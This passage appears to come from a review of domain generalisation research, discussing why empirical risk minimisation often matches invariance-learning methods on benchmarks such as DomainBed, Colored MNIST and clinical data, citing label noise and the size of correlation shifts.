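When ERM does as well as methods that learn invariance, one reason may be that the benchmark has no misleading feature for ERM to learn. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) argues that in standard collections for domain generalisation and UDA, such as VLCS, the features that distinguish the domains do not correlate with the classes. A sketch looks different from a photograph, for example, but is no more likely to show a dog. *Spawrious* (2023) similarly criticises DomainBed, where Colored MNIST is the only dataset aimed at spurious correlations. It adds that Waterbirds and CelebA have such correlations but, in their usual form, no unseen test domain.

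A change in the correlation favours invariance only if it is large enough. In the linear example, the averaging predictor outperforms the causal one until γ has fallen from 1 to about 0.38. A benchmark in which γ fell less than that would favour ERM, however good a method was at finding the causal predictor. Machlanski and colleagues connect this point to work by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) on whether domain generalisation datasets are suitable for testing causal representation learning. Salaudeen and colleagues discuss a condition called spurious correlation reversal, which Machlanski and colleagues cite as an example of why causal modelling needs a large shift to help.

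Nastl and Hardt similarly found in their own simulations that using all features gave the best target accuracy unless the shift was strong and affected only the anticausal features, in which case causal features did better.

Label quality can also affect the ranking. Models that are more accurate in the source are often more accurate in the target too. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that this relationship broke down on Colored MNIST and on a modified collection of satellite images when some training labels were wrong and the models fitted them exactly. On the satellite images, the relationship held when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the models had memorised the errors. Two benchmarks with the same shift could therefore lead to different conclusions about ERM if one has noisier labels.

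*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to clinical data and reversed them in the test domain. Domain generalisation methods significantly outperformed ERM only when the correlation was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, they were far less accurate than a model trained on data without the artificial correlation.

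Benchmarks built with strong reversals can show whether a method finds invariant features, but not how often a developer will need such a method. Natural shifts may seldom be so extreme. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model, for instance, lost accuracy at the new hospital but still ranked patients far better than chance. Nastl and Hardt say it is up to advocates of causal methods to provide real datasets on which the methods succeed. They mention one candidate, Terra Incognita, a collection of wild animal photographs on which a recent causal method has had promising results.
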